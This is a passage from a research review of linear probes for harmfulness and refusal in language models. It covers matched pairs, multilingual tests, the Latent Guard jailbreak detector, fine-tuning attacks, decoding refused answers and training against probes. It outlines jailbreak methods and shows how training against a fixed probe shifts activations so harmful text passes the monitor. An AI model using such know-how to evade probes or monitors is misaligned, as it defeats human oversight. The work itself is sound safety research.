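Unlike the mean difference, the three activation classifiers block few legitimate requests, and none of XSTest's 250 safe prompts. But they miss at least a third of the harmful requests, although they caught 92% to 97% of held-out AdvBench prompts. Whether a probe trained on broad data blocks too much or misses too much therefore depends on the fitting rule and on where its threshold falls.

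Refitting the threshold lowers logistic regression's error to 16% in both Qwen models and Mistral-Small-24B, which is much better than guessing but still poor for a filter. Refitting also requires labelled pairs.

The text-only baselines had AUROCs of 0.976 and 0.987 on the broad data but fell almost to chance on the pairs. The probes kept more of their accuracy, so they had learned something from the broad data that these baselines had not.

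### The criteria and the cases in between

Schwarz set criteria in advance for what would count as an "entanglement wall". One criterion is that a probe must fail by a statistically clear margin in at least one of three ways: catching less than 90% of the harmful requests, blocking more than 20% of the legitimate requests paired with them, or blocking more than 10% of XSTest's safe prompts.

The opposite result must meet all seven of the following conditions. AUROC may fall by at most 0.10, and the probe must put at least 80% of the pairs in the right order. Its error with a refitted threshold may be at most 20%. The probe must catch at least 80% of the harmful requests. It may block at most 20% of the partners overall, at most 40% in the worst category, and at most 10% of XSTest's safe prompts. Results that fit neither pattern count as mixed.

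This makes the opposite result difficult to reach, and some classifiers have features of both patterns. Logistic regression in Qwen2.5-7B ordered 97% of the pairs correctly, had a 16% error with a refitted threshold and blocked only one of the 70 partners. Its AUROC fell by 0.106, just over the limit, but more seriously, it caught only half of the harmful requests.

A covariance-corrected mean difference came closest to working. Schwarz fitted it in three of the models on 3,008 other requests from 43 categories, after labelling each one by whether the requested action was harmful. On the main set, it scored the harmful request above its legitimate partner in every pair, with AUROCs of 0.945 to 0.974. With a threshold set on further requests from the same collection, it caught 94% to 97% of the harmful requests and blocked 16% to 26% of the partners. On the set of 217 pairs, it caught 81%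 to 85% and blocked 5% to 7%. The lower confidence bound on that detection rate was 0.798 in Llama and Mistral-7B, just short of the required 0.80.

These figures may be optimistic, because Schwarz chose this method for the threshold test after seeing how well it ranked the pairs. The training data and the fitting rule both changed, so the improvement can't be attributed to either change alone. Still, the training data contained no matched pairs, so the probe's results are evidence against the idea that linear probes can't separate requests on the same topic.

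### Training on the pairs themselves

Matched training examples can remove a shortcut based on topic, just as they remove one based on form. In the toy example, the averages of the harmful and legitimate requests differ by (0, 1), so a probe trained on the four pairs does not use the topic and separates the four harmful requests from the four legitimate ones.

The real classifiers also perform well again when trained on matched pairs. For the two 7-billion-parameter models and Llama, Schwarz trained logistic regression on four fifths of the main set and tested it on the rest. AUROC was 0.986 to 0.995, and the error with a refitted threshold was 4% to 9%. Without refitting, the same classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.972 to 0.982 on the 120 pairs and 0.939 to 0.973 on the 217 pairs. Nonlinear classifiers did no better overall.

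The activations differ between harmful and legitimate requests on the same topic, and a linear probe can detect the difference. The probe trained on broad data did not learn it because the harmful and everyday prompts in that data also differed in topic, which was enough to separate them. The problem is therefore the prompts chosen for training rather than a limit of linear probes. A "general harm direction" fitted to the same prompts may largely represent dangerous subjects, and a hierarchy built on it would then be a hierarchy of topics.

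It is less clear what the recovered difference consists of. Adding activations to a text-based predictor did not improve its AUROC on the pairs (the changes were between −0.002 and −0.005, within the margin of error). The pair-trained probes may therefore rely on cues in the text, such as "authorised" or "audit". Such words sometimes do make a request legitimate, but an attacker can also include them in a harmful request.

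In an earlier version of the paper, linear probes trained on an earlier collection of 163 pairs had AUROCs of 0.895 to 0.929, which fell to between 0.72 and 0.78 when a whole batch of generated pairs was left out of training. Word-based classifiers fell from about 0.85 to below 0.60 in the same test. The linear probes had apparently learned some features of how each batch was written. At thresholds that caught 95% of the harmful requests, they also blocked 80% to 93% of XSTest's safe prompts. The probes in the current version transfer well between sets, which is more encouraging, but all the sets come from the same project and follow the same rules.

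Schwarz showed Qwen2.5-32B both requests from each of 151 pairs, in both orders, and asked which would be more harmful to fulfil. The model answered correctly 98% of the time, while a mean-difference probe on its activations ranked 87% of these pairs correctly. Comparing two requests side by side is easier than judging one alone, but the result suggests that the broad probe misses information the model has.

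### How well the pairs are matched

The pairs are synthetic. A compressed version of Qwen2.5-32B, also one of the five tested models, generated the main set. Schwarz, an independent researcher, was the main author and reviewer, so the labels largely reflect one person's view of what is legitimate.

Schwarz had another language model label all 900 requests without seeing the original labels. Its labels matched the originals on 94% of requests, and removing the pairs with contradictory labels changed AUROC by at most 0.023. The labels therefore seem reasonably robust, but the matching is less so. The second model rated the two requests in a pair as sharing a topic in 93% of its assessments, but as having a similar form in only 72%. Differences in form could help a classifier trained on the pairs, and could also raise or lower a broad probe's scores.

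The Llama and Qwen2.5-7B models are abliterated, meaning their refusal direction has been removed, so they are not the versions most people use. This may not matter much, because removing that direction hardly affected Llorente-Saguer's probes. False blocking was also high in the other three models, which are ordinary instruction-tuned ones. All of this evidence comes from single requests, but a real analyst's earlier messages might make the purpose clear.

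### Hard negatives in other languages

The choice of harmless prompts also affects whether a probe appears to work across languages. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, studied three models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages with a lot of text on the web, such as English and Chinese, but only 43.9% in languages with very little, such as Swahili and Yoruba. A harm direction fitted on the well-resourced languages still separated harmful from harmless prompts in the others, with an AUROC above 0.85 in most cases.

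Harmful prompts in the poorly resourced languages scored lower, so a threshold chosen using well-resourced languages could miss them. One or two labelled examples per class in the new language were often enough to choose a better threshold. Aziz and colleagues conclude that the models represent harmfulness in these languages but often fail to act on it.

Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, object that the harmless prompts in that study were too easy to distinguish from the harmful ones. They trained logistic regression probes on activations from Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B for English prompts, then tested them on machine translations into nine languages. In the easy condition, the probes had to separate AdvBench prompts from Alpaca prompts, and in the hard condition, unsafe XSTest prompts from the safe ones that resemble them.

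In the easy condition, AUROC in Qwen was at least 0.977 in every language. In the hard condition it was still 0.997 in English, but it fell to 0.791 in Telugu, 0.786 in Swahili and 0.561 in Amharic, which is close to guessing. The table shows the average drop in AUROC from the easy to the hard condition:

| Languages | Qwen2.5-7B | Aya-Expanse-8B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| French, Spanish, Mandarin (high-resource) | 0.017 | 0.008 |
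| Vietnamese, Arabic, Hindi (mid-resource) | 0.042 | 0.019 |
| Telugu, Swahili, Amharic (low-resource) | 0.276 | 0.251 |

Changing the threshold can't fix a drop in AUROC, so poor calibration isn't the only problem in low-resource languages. The test is also easier than one with new prompts would be, because the non-English prompts are translations of the English prompts the probe was trained on.

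However, the two conditions use different probes as well as different test prompts. Each probe was trained on different English data and on activations from a different layer (in Qwen, layer 13 for the easy condition and 23 for the hard one). The results therefore show that the distinction in XSTest transfers poorly to low-resource languages, but not that the easy probe would fail on the hard prompts. XSTest also controls wording more than topic (killing a Python process and killing a person are different topics), so the experiment is not a multilingual version of Schwarz's test.

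Bad translation is another possible explanation. Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English and measured how closely they matched the originals. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese had similar scores, but AUROC in Qwen fell by 0.208 in Telugu, 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese, so generally poor translation is a less likely cause. But many safe XSTest prompts depend on the sense of a single word. If the translator uses the word for killing a living thing in the prompt about the Python process, the translated prompt may no longer be clearly safe, yet the back-translation will still contain "kill". Native speakers would have to check whether the labels are still correct for the translated prompts.

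The amount of training text may not be the direct cause either. The models' tokenisers split words in some low-resource languages into many more pieces. Qwen uses about eight tokens per English word in Telugu, compared with about one in Mandarin. Once Balani and Panda accounted for this and translation quality, the effect of resource level was no longer statistically significant in either model. Hindi does not fit this explanation well, because Qwen uses about as many tokens for it as for Amharic, but AUROC for Hindi fell by only 0.069. Nine languages are too few to separate these causes.

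## Whether probe scores follow the model's judgement and behaviour

A probe can correctly separate harmful from harmless requests and still reveal little about what the model will do with them. Most prompts can't show whether a probe's score follows harmfulness or the model's behaviour, because models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones. Suppose a model refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests and 5 of 100 harmless ones. A probe that always matches the prompt's label then predicts refusal correctly in 190 of 200 cases, or 95%, without using any information about refusal. Only the other ten requests can separate the two explanations. If the score follows behaviour, the five refused harmless requests should score high and the five answered harmful ones low.

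A score that passes this test might still only correlate with the behaviour, so steering along the direction should also change the model's judgement of the request or its output. Refusal and harmful output also need separate measures, so *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) scores each reply twice, once by searching for refusal phrases and once with a safety classifier. If the aim is only to predict refusal, a probe can be trained on refusals instead of prompt labels, as *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) does for reasoning models.

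### Before and after the template

Zhao and colleagues ran the most direct test, on the chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 with seven or eight billion parameters. They compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the chat template that follows it. Activations at both positions can depend on the whole request.

Leaving out the template markers that follow the request lowered the share of AdvBench requests that each model refused, from 100% to 85% in Llama 2, from 96% to 59% in Llama 3 and from 98% to 81% in Qwen2.

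At each position, they then averaged the activations of refused harmful requests and those of accepted harmless ones. An activation h gets the score

s(h) = cos(h, μ(refused harmful)) − cos(h, μ(accepted harmless))

which is positive if h is closer to the refused harmful average. This amounts to a linear probe on activations rescaled to length one. In both averages the label and the behaviour coincide, so the test is where the other two kinds of request fall:

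| Request | At the last token of the request | At the last token of the template |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | closer to refused harmful | closer to accepted harmless |
| Harmless but refused | closer to accepted harmless | closer to refused harmful |

On average, the score follows the harmfulness of the request at the first position and the model's behaviour at the second, though individual requests deviate. Zhao and colleagues repeated the test at neighbouring tokens and found the harmfulness pattern in all three models only at the last token of the request.

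That position has a weakness, though, because the last token of a request is often a punctuation mark, and it differs between datasets. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) fitted harm directions at the same position in 75 training runs and found that the token ending the instruction explained the harm scores in 71 of them. Zhao and colleagues took their refused harmless requests from XSTest, whose safe prompts are questions, and their harmless average includes other XSTest prompts. A shared question mark may therefore partly explain why the refused requests are near that average.

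### The reply-inversion task

Steering is less open to this objection. Zhao and colleagues computed a harm direction at the last token of the request and a refusal direction at the last token of the template. Adding the harm direction to Llama 3's activations made it refuse up to 94% of harmless requests, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse up to 100%. In the other two models, the harm direction caused far fewer refusals. This fits the steering results in OLMo, which suggest that harmfulness is only one input to refusal.

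Since both directions can cause refusals, refusal rates can't show whether the directions represent different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a task in which the model should be more likely to answer yes when a request seems more harmful. They follow the request with a question such as "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and tell the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". If the request is harmless, such as one about killing the lights in a room, the right answer is "No", a typical refusal word. The right answer for a harmful request is "Certainly", which models often say when they start to comply.

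| Request | Change to the activations | Answer before | Usual answer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | add the harm direction | No | Certainly |
| Harmless | add the refusal direction | No | No |
| Harmless | subtract the refusal direction | No | Certainly |
| Harmful | subtract the harm direction | Certainly | No |
| Harmful | subtract the refusal direction | Certainly | Certainly |

The third row is the most informative. Subtracting the refusal direction from a harmless request tends to switch the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly", which here means that the request is harmful. If the direction represented harm, the answer should have stayed at "No". The direction seems to push the answer towards agreeing or disagreeing words, whatever they mean in context. The harm direction, by contrast, changes the answer as a changed judgement would. Park and colleagues later adapted the same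 task for their category residuals.

However, the comparison is not perfectly matched, because the two interventions differ in position as well as direction. Zhao and colleagues added the harm direction only at tokens before the question, but added the refusal direction at all tokens, including the template, because adding it only at the request's tokens had almost no effect. Adding the refusal direction to a harmless request also leaves the answer at "No", which it already was, whereas a model that was really refusing would decline to answer the question.

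Later studies find the same separation in other models, though it is clearer in some than in others. *HARC* (2026) compared harm and refusal directions in five model families. At the prompt, the two were most clearly separate in Llama and Gemma, and more entangled in Mistral and Qwen. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compared the refusal direction with a direction for moral approval or disapproval, both taken from the token just before the model replies. Their cosine similarity was 0.10 in OLMo 3, 0.08 in Llama 3.1 and 0.32 in Qwen2.5. Removing the refusal direction from OLMo 3 reduced its refusal rate from 25% to zero but hardly changed the accuracy of its moral judgements (75% and 73%).

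Reblitz-Richardson also tested what refusal depends on in the same model, OLMo 3, by copying part of the moral information in one request's activations into those of another, using 42 matched pairs of requests. Copying more of this information changed the model's moral judgement further, but the effect on refusal grew no larger than it was with a single harm direction. Refusal in OLMo 3 therefore uses something like general harm, but about three quarters of what drove refusal lay outside the moral information. A similar test in Llama suggested that its refusals use broader moral content.

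### Is the refusal direction about grammar?

A post on an AI safety forum offers a simpler account of the refusal direction, that it tracks register rather than danger, with register meaning whether a sentence is an instruction ("Write a tutorial on how to make a bomb") or a statement ("Bombs are explosive devices…"). The author built 20 sets of four sentences, each with a harmful and a neutral version in both registers. In nine models with 82 million to eight billion parameters, the author measured how far each sentence lay along a direction fitted to pairs of phrases such as "I can't" and "Of course".

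Register explained about 64% of the variation left after accounting for content, whereas content explained 8% after accounting for register. In 77% of the sets, the neutral version scored higher than the harmful one. For example, "candle" scored above "bomb". The author concludes that the direction measures how much a text resembles a typical instruction.

The result is a good reason for caution about datasets that contain only instructions, but it is weak evidence about the usual refusal direction. That direction comes from comparing requests at the end of the chat template, while the post's direction comes from refusal and compliance phrases averaged over all their tokens. The post does not show that steering along its direction changes refusals. Statements also request nothing, so it would be surprising if a direction related to refusing requests gave similar results on statements and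 instructions.

The author then fitted a second direction to differences such as "bomb" minus "candle", with both sentences phrased as instructions. Content explained less than 1% of the variation along this direction, while register still explained 61%. The fitting method, rather than the lack of a direction for harmful content, may explain this result. The author took the first principal component of the differences, a method that usually begins by subtracting their average, which is what the harmful sentences have in common. For example, the differences (1, 2) and (1, −2) share the part (1, 0), but after subtracting the average, the first component is (0, 1). The natural choice would have been to use the average itself as the direction.

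### Different harms, similar refusals

Harm directions vary more between kinds of harm than refusal directions do. When Zhao and colleagues fitted both for each CatQA category in Qwen2, the harm direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine of 0.60 with the harm directions for the other categories, compared with 0.89 for the refusal directions. Both figures come from the same category prompts, so a shared baseline could raise them but would not by itself explain the gap.

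These differences affect the model's answers. Zhao and colleagues took harmful requests from the hate category, subtracted one category's harm direction, and counted how often the model then denied that the request could cause harm.

| Harm direction subtracted | "No" answers at the best layer |
|---|---|
| Hate, harassment and violence | 100% |
| Adult content | 100% |
| Average of all categories | 52% |
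| Political campaigning | 32% |

Unless the researchers rescaled the average direction, some of its shortfall on hate could come from its moving activations less. If 11 directions have equal length and a cosine of 0.6 with one another, their average moves an activation only 64% as far along the hate direction as the hate direction itself does. Without this difference, the average might be expected to do as well as the hate direction if the model judged hate only by a general component of harm. Political campaigning may do badly because CatQA's category includes activities such as lobbying that contain little harm of any kind. The results show that the directions are not interchangeable, but are compatible with a hierarchy in which categories contain different amounts of the general component.

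### Latent Guard

In many jailbreaks, the label and the model's behaviour disagree. Zhao and colleagues averaged the score s over all layers to get one harm score and one refusal score per prompt. Adversarial suffixes (strings of odd tokens that make a model comply) and role-playing templates generally made the refusal score negative, but the harm score often stayed high. Persuasive rewordings sometimes made the harm score negative too.

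A harm probe can therefore correctly identify a request as harmful even when the model goes on to answer it. This is useful for monitoring, because the probe can flag a jailbreak that the model is about to answer. But the score would be a poor predictor of whether the model will answer.

Zhao and colleagues used this idea to build a detector, Latent Guard, which flags a request if its harm score is positive. They computed the averages from 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. The table compares Latent Guard with the dedicated safety classifier Llama Guard 3 on prompts that each model handles wrongly. Accuracy is the share of prompts flagged, except in the last column, where it is the share not flagged.

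| Model and detector | Suffix | Persuasion | Template | Harmful, accepted | Harmless, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, Latent Guard | 100% | 41.6% | 100% | 93.9% | 100% |
| Llama 2, Llama Guard 3 | 100% | 0% | 76.0% | 45.5% | 84.4% |
| Llama 3, Latent Guard | 91.0% | 65.0% | 100% | 59.3% | 78.5% |
| Llama 3, Llama Guard 3 | 99.2% | 6.8% | 50.0% | 37.3% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2, Latent Guard | 100% | 75.0% | 53.5% | 54.6% | 91.6% |
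| Qwen2, Llama Guard 3 | 97.8% | 17.8% | 91.4% | 59.4% | 50.0% |

Latent Guard does better in 11 of the 15 comparisons and ties in one. The averages behind these figures include some harmful requests that the model accepted, where label and behaviour differ, because Zhao and colleagues found that adding them improved the detector.

It did much worse on data from other sources. On ToxicChat, the versions based on Qwen2 and Llama 3 caught only 34% and 32% of the unsafe prompts, while Llama Guard 3 caught 47%. They also flagged 20% and 17% of the safe prompts, compared with 7% for Llama Guard 3. On a moderation dataset from OpenAI, they caught between 20% and 53% of the harmful texts, depending on the category.

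The Llama 2 version caught at least 80% in every category of that dataset. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to its harm directions, which are more alike across categories than those of the two newer models. But the Llama 2 version also flagged 65% of ToxicChat's safe prompts, so its high catch rate may come from flagging most prompts rather than from a shared component that helps with unfamiliar harms.

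Adding a small number of harmful examples from the new dataset, such as 50, raised the detection rate to between 83% and 96% in Qwen2 and Llama 3. The published comparison covers only harmful texts, so it doesn't show how many more harmless texts the adjusted detector would flag.

### After fine-tuning on harmful answers

Fine-tuning a model on harmful requests paired with compliant answers can remove its refusals, so it is a useful test of whether harm scores disappear too. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 such examples. The models began to accept new harmful requests, but the harm score at the last token of these requests hardly changed.

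*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports a much larger change inside the model. After harmful fine-tuning for code generation, the probability of beginning with a refusal fell from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07 across five models, and their harmfulness directions rotated by 54.4° on average. This need not contradict the stable scores, since earlier sections described directions that rotated without much loss of AUROC. The two studies also used different training data.

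To be useful as a monitor, a probe fitted before the attack must still work afterwards. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) tested this with a probe trained on 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. The probe's AUROC on the attacked model was 0.824 to 0.942, depending on the layer and the training run, compared with 0.813 for a classifier that used only the words. The probe still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones for the most part, but in the worst case it did hardly better than the word-only classifier. A low refusal rate after fine-tuning therefore doesn't imply a low harm score. Probes also kept working in the abliterated models discussed earlier, which supports the same conclusion.

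### Answers the model withholds

A model's activations may also contain the answer it refuses to give. Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) studied this in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* using questions with numerical answers, such as the average IQ of people in an occupation or the share who have a criminal record. Many of these questions have no reliable true answer, so the researchers tried to predict what the model would say if it did not refuse.

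They first used jailbreak prompts to get those answers from two Gemma 2 chat models and Yi-6B-Chat. One prompt gave five invented examples with random answers before asking the real question. Then they gave the models a neutral sentence unrelated to the question, "This document describes" followed by the name of the occupation, country, political leader or invented person. They used linear regression to predict the jailbroken answer from the activation at the last token of this sentence.

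In Gemma-2-9B, the correlation between predicted and actual answers was around 0.7 for most questions and sometimes above 0.9. The two smaller models often reached about 0.6. Predictions worked best for countries, fairly well for occupations, and much less well for political leaders and invented people. A model is unlikely to have a stored answer about an invented person, and jailbroken answers about real people may vary too much to predict.

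These correlations are somewhat inflated because Shrivastava and Holtzman report the layer that scored best on the evaluation data. When they used activations from the five-example jailbreak, most correlations rose by more than 0.1. The jailbreak prompt may therefore help create part of the answer instead of just letting the model output one that already exists.

They also trained regressions on base models, which don't refuse, and applied them to the chat versions. This often worked nearly as well as training on the chat model for countries, but it often failed for leaders and invented people. Where it worked, refusal training had evidently preserved much of the information.

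To find out whether the models use this information, Shrivastava and Holtzman asked them questions such as which of two occupations has the higher average IQ, with up to 15,000 pairs per question. The answers gave each occupation a rank, and in Gemma-2-9B these ranks correlated above 0.7 with the regression's predictions for IQ and for the share of women. Shrivastava and Holtzman conclude that the model uses the decoded information.

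That claim goes beyond the evidence, because the study did not steer the activations, and the comparisons also needed a jailbreak. An occupation's name is enough to roughly guess the share of women in it, so vectors from an unrelated language model might predict both sets of answers. Gemma-2-9B refused only 10% of the questions about the share of women, so that result hardly concerns withheld knowledge. The IQ result is more relevant, because the model refused 80% of those questions. Every answer was a number, so none of these results cover requests for harmful instructions.

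### Training a model against its probe

Training a model to lower its harm scores can leave its output largely harmful. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, reports this result for models without a working refusal mechanism that were trained with a fixed probe. Harmful output fell substantially when the researchers updated the probe during training.

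*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes a closely matching experiment in more detail. The models were an abliterated Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, whose developers never trained it to refuse. The researchers fitted probes on 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers from BeaverTails. Unlike most probes in earlier sections, these read the tokens of the model's answer, not the request. During training the model writes an answer, the probe gives each token a score z, and the token adds

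max(0, 1 + z)

to the training loss, so every token should score −1 or less. A second term penalises changes in how the model answers ordinary requests.

A one-dimensional example shows how a fixed probe fails. Suppose harmful answers have activation h = 3, harmless ones have h = 0, and the probe's score is z = h − 1.5. Harmful answers then score 1.5 and have a loss of 2.5. If the model shifts all its activations by −2.5, harmful answers score −1 and their loss is zero. But harmful and harmless answers are still 3 apart, and if later layers adjust to the shift, the model can write the same text. A probe refitted after the shift would put the boundary at −1, halfway between the two groups, and harmful answers would score 1.5 again.

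The workshop study found this kind of shift with fixed probes. Training moved activations across the probe's boundary, while harmfulness remained linearly readable from them. The probe was accurate at the start, but after training its scores no longer matched the text. The score of a probe used as a fixed training target is therefore poor evidence that the training worked.

Updating the probe prevents this, probably because of the data used for refitting. The researchers refit it on the same labelled answers, passed through the current model. As long as the model represents harmful and harmless text differently, the new probe can detect the difference, so the model can reliably get low scores only by writing harmless text. This would also explain why a new probe detected harmfulness after training about as well as in the original model. With the same amount of data, the method gave a better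 balance of safety and general ability than DPO, a standard way to train on preferred and rejected answers.

The trained models rarely refused outright. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the trained Llama model treated "bomb" as meaning an exceptionally tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Instead of refusing, it gave a harmless answer to a request that would ordinarily be labelled harmful, so a search for refusal phrases would miss the change in behaviour. The probes read only the answer, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model still represents the request itself as harmful.

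### A shared mechanism for writing harmful answers

Orgad and colleagues made several kinds of harmful answer rarer by removing weights that matter for one kind, and the models could still recognise harmful requests. To choose the weights, they estimated how much harder it would be for the model to produce a set of harmful answers if each weight were set to zero. They then removed the weights with the largest estimated effect, except those that were also important for ordinary tasks.

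Removing about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights (40,000 to 80,000 in a model with eight billion parameters) made harmful answers much rarer, even under strong jailbreaks. General abilities remained largely intact, but the models became worse at following instructions and refused more harmless questions about finance.

The effect carried over between almost all pairs of categories, for example from malware to hate speech. Even when Orgad and colleagues disabled refusal and wrote the start of the answer, the edited models often produced incoherent text instead of harmful instructions, so extra refusal doesn't fully explain the drop.

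Conversely, removing the weights for refusal left models still able to write harmful answers. Models without the weights for writing harmful answers tended to refuse even when asked whether a request was harmful, so Orgad and colleagues had to write the start of the answer to find out what these models could still recognise.

The removed weights are necessary for harmful answers but not sufficient, because a model that keeps only those weights doesn't function. Fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored the model's ability to write such answers, so most of the knowledge behind them remained. In checkpoints of OLMo 3, the shared mechanism became separable from refusal only when developers trained the model to prefer safe answers over unsafe ones. Orgad and colleagues conclude that safety training concentrates the ability to write harmful answers in fewer weights.

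This is stronger evidence than the similarity of probe directions that different kinds of harm share something inside the model, because removing the weights changes what the model writes. But it concerns how the model produces answers, while most harm probes are applied to its activations on requests.
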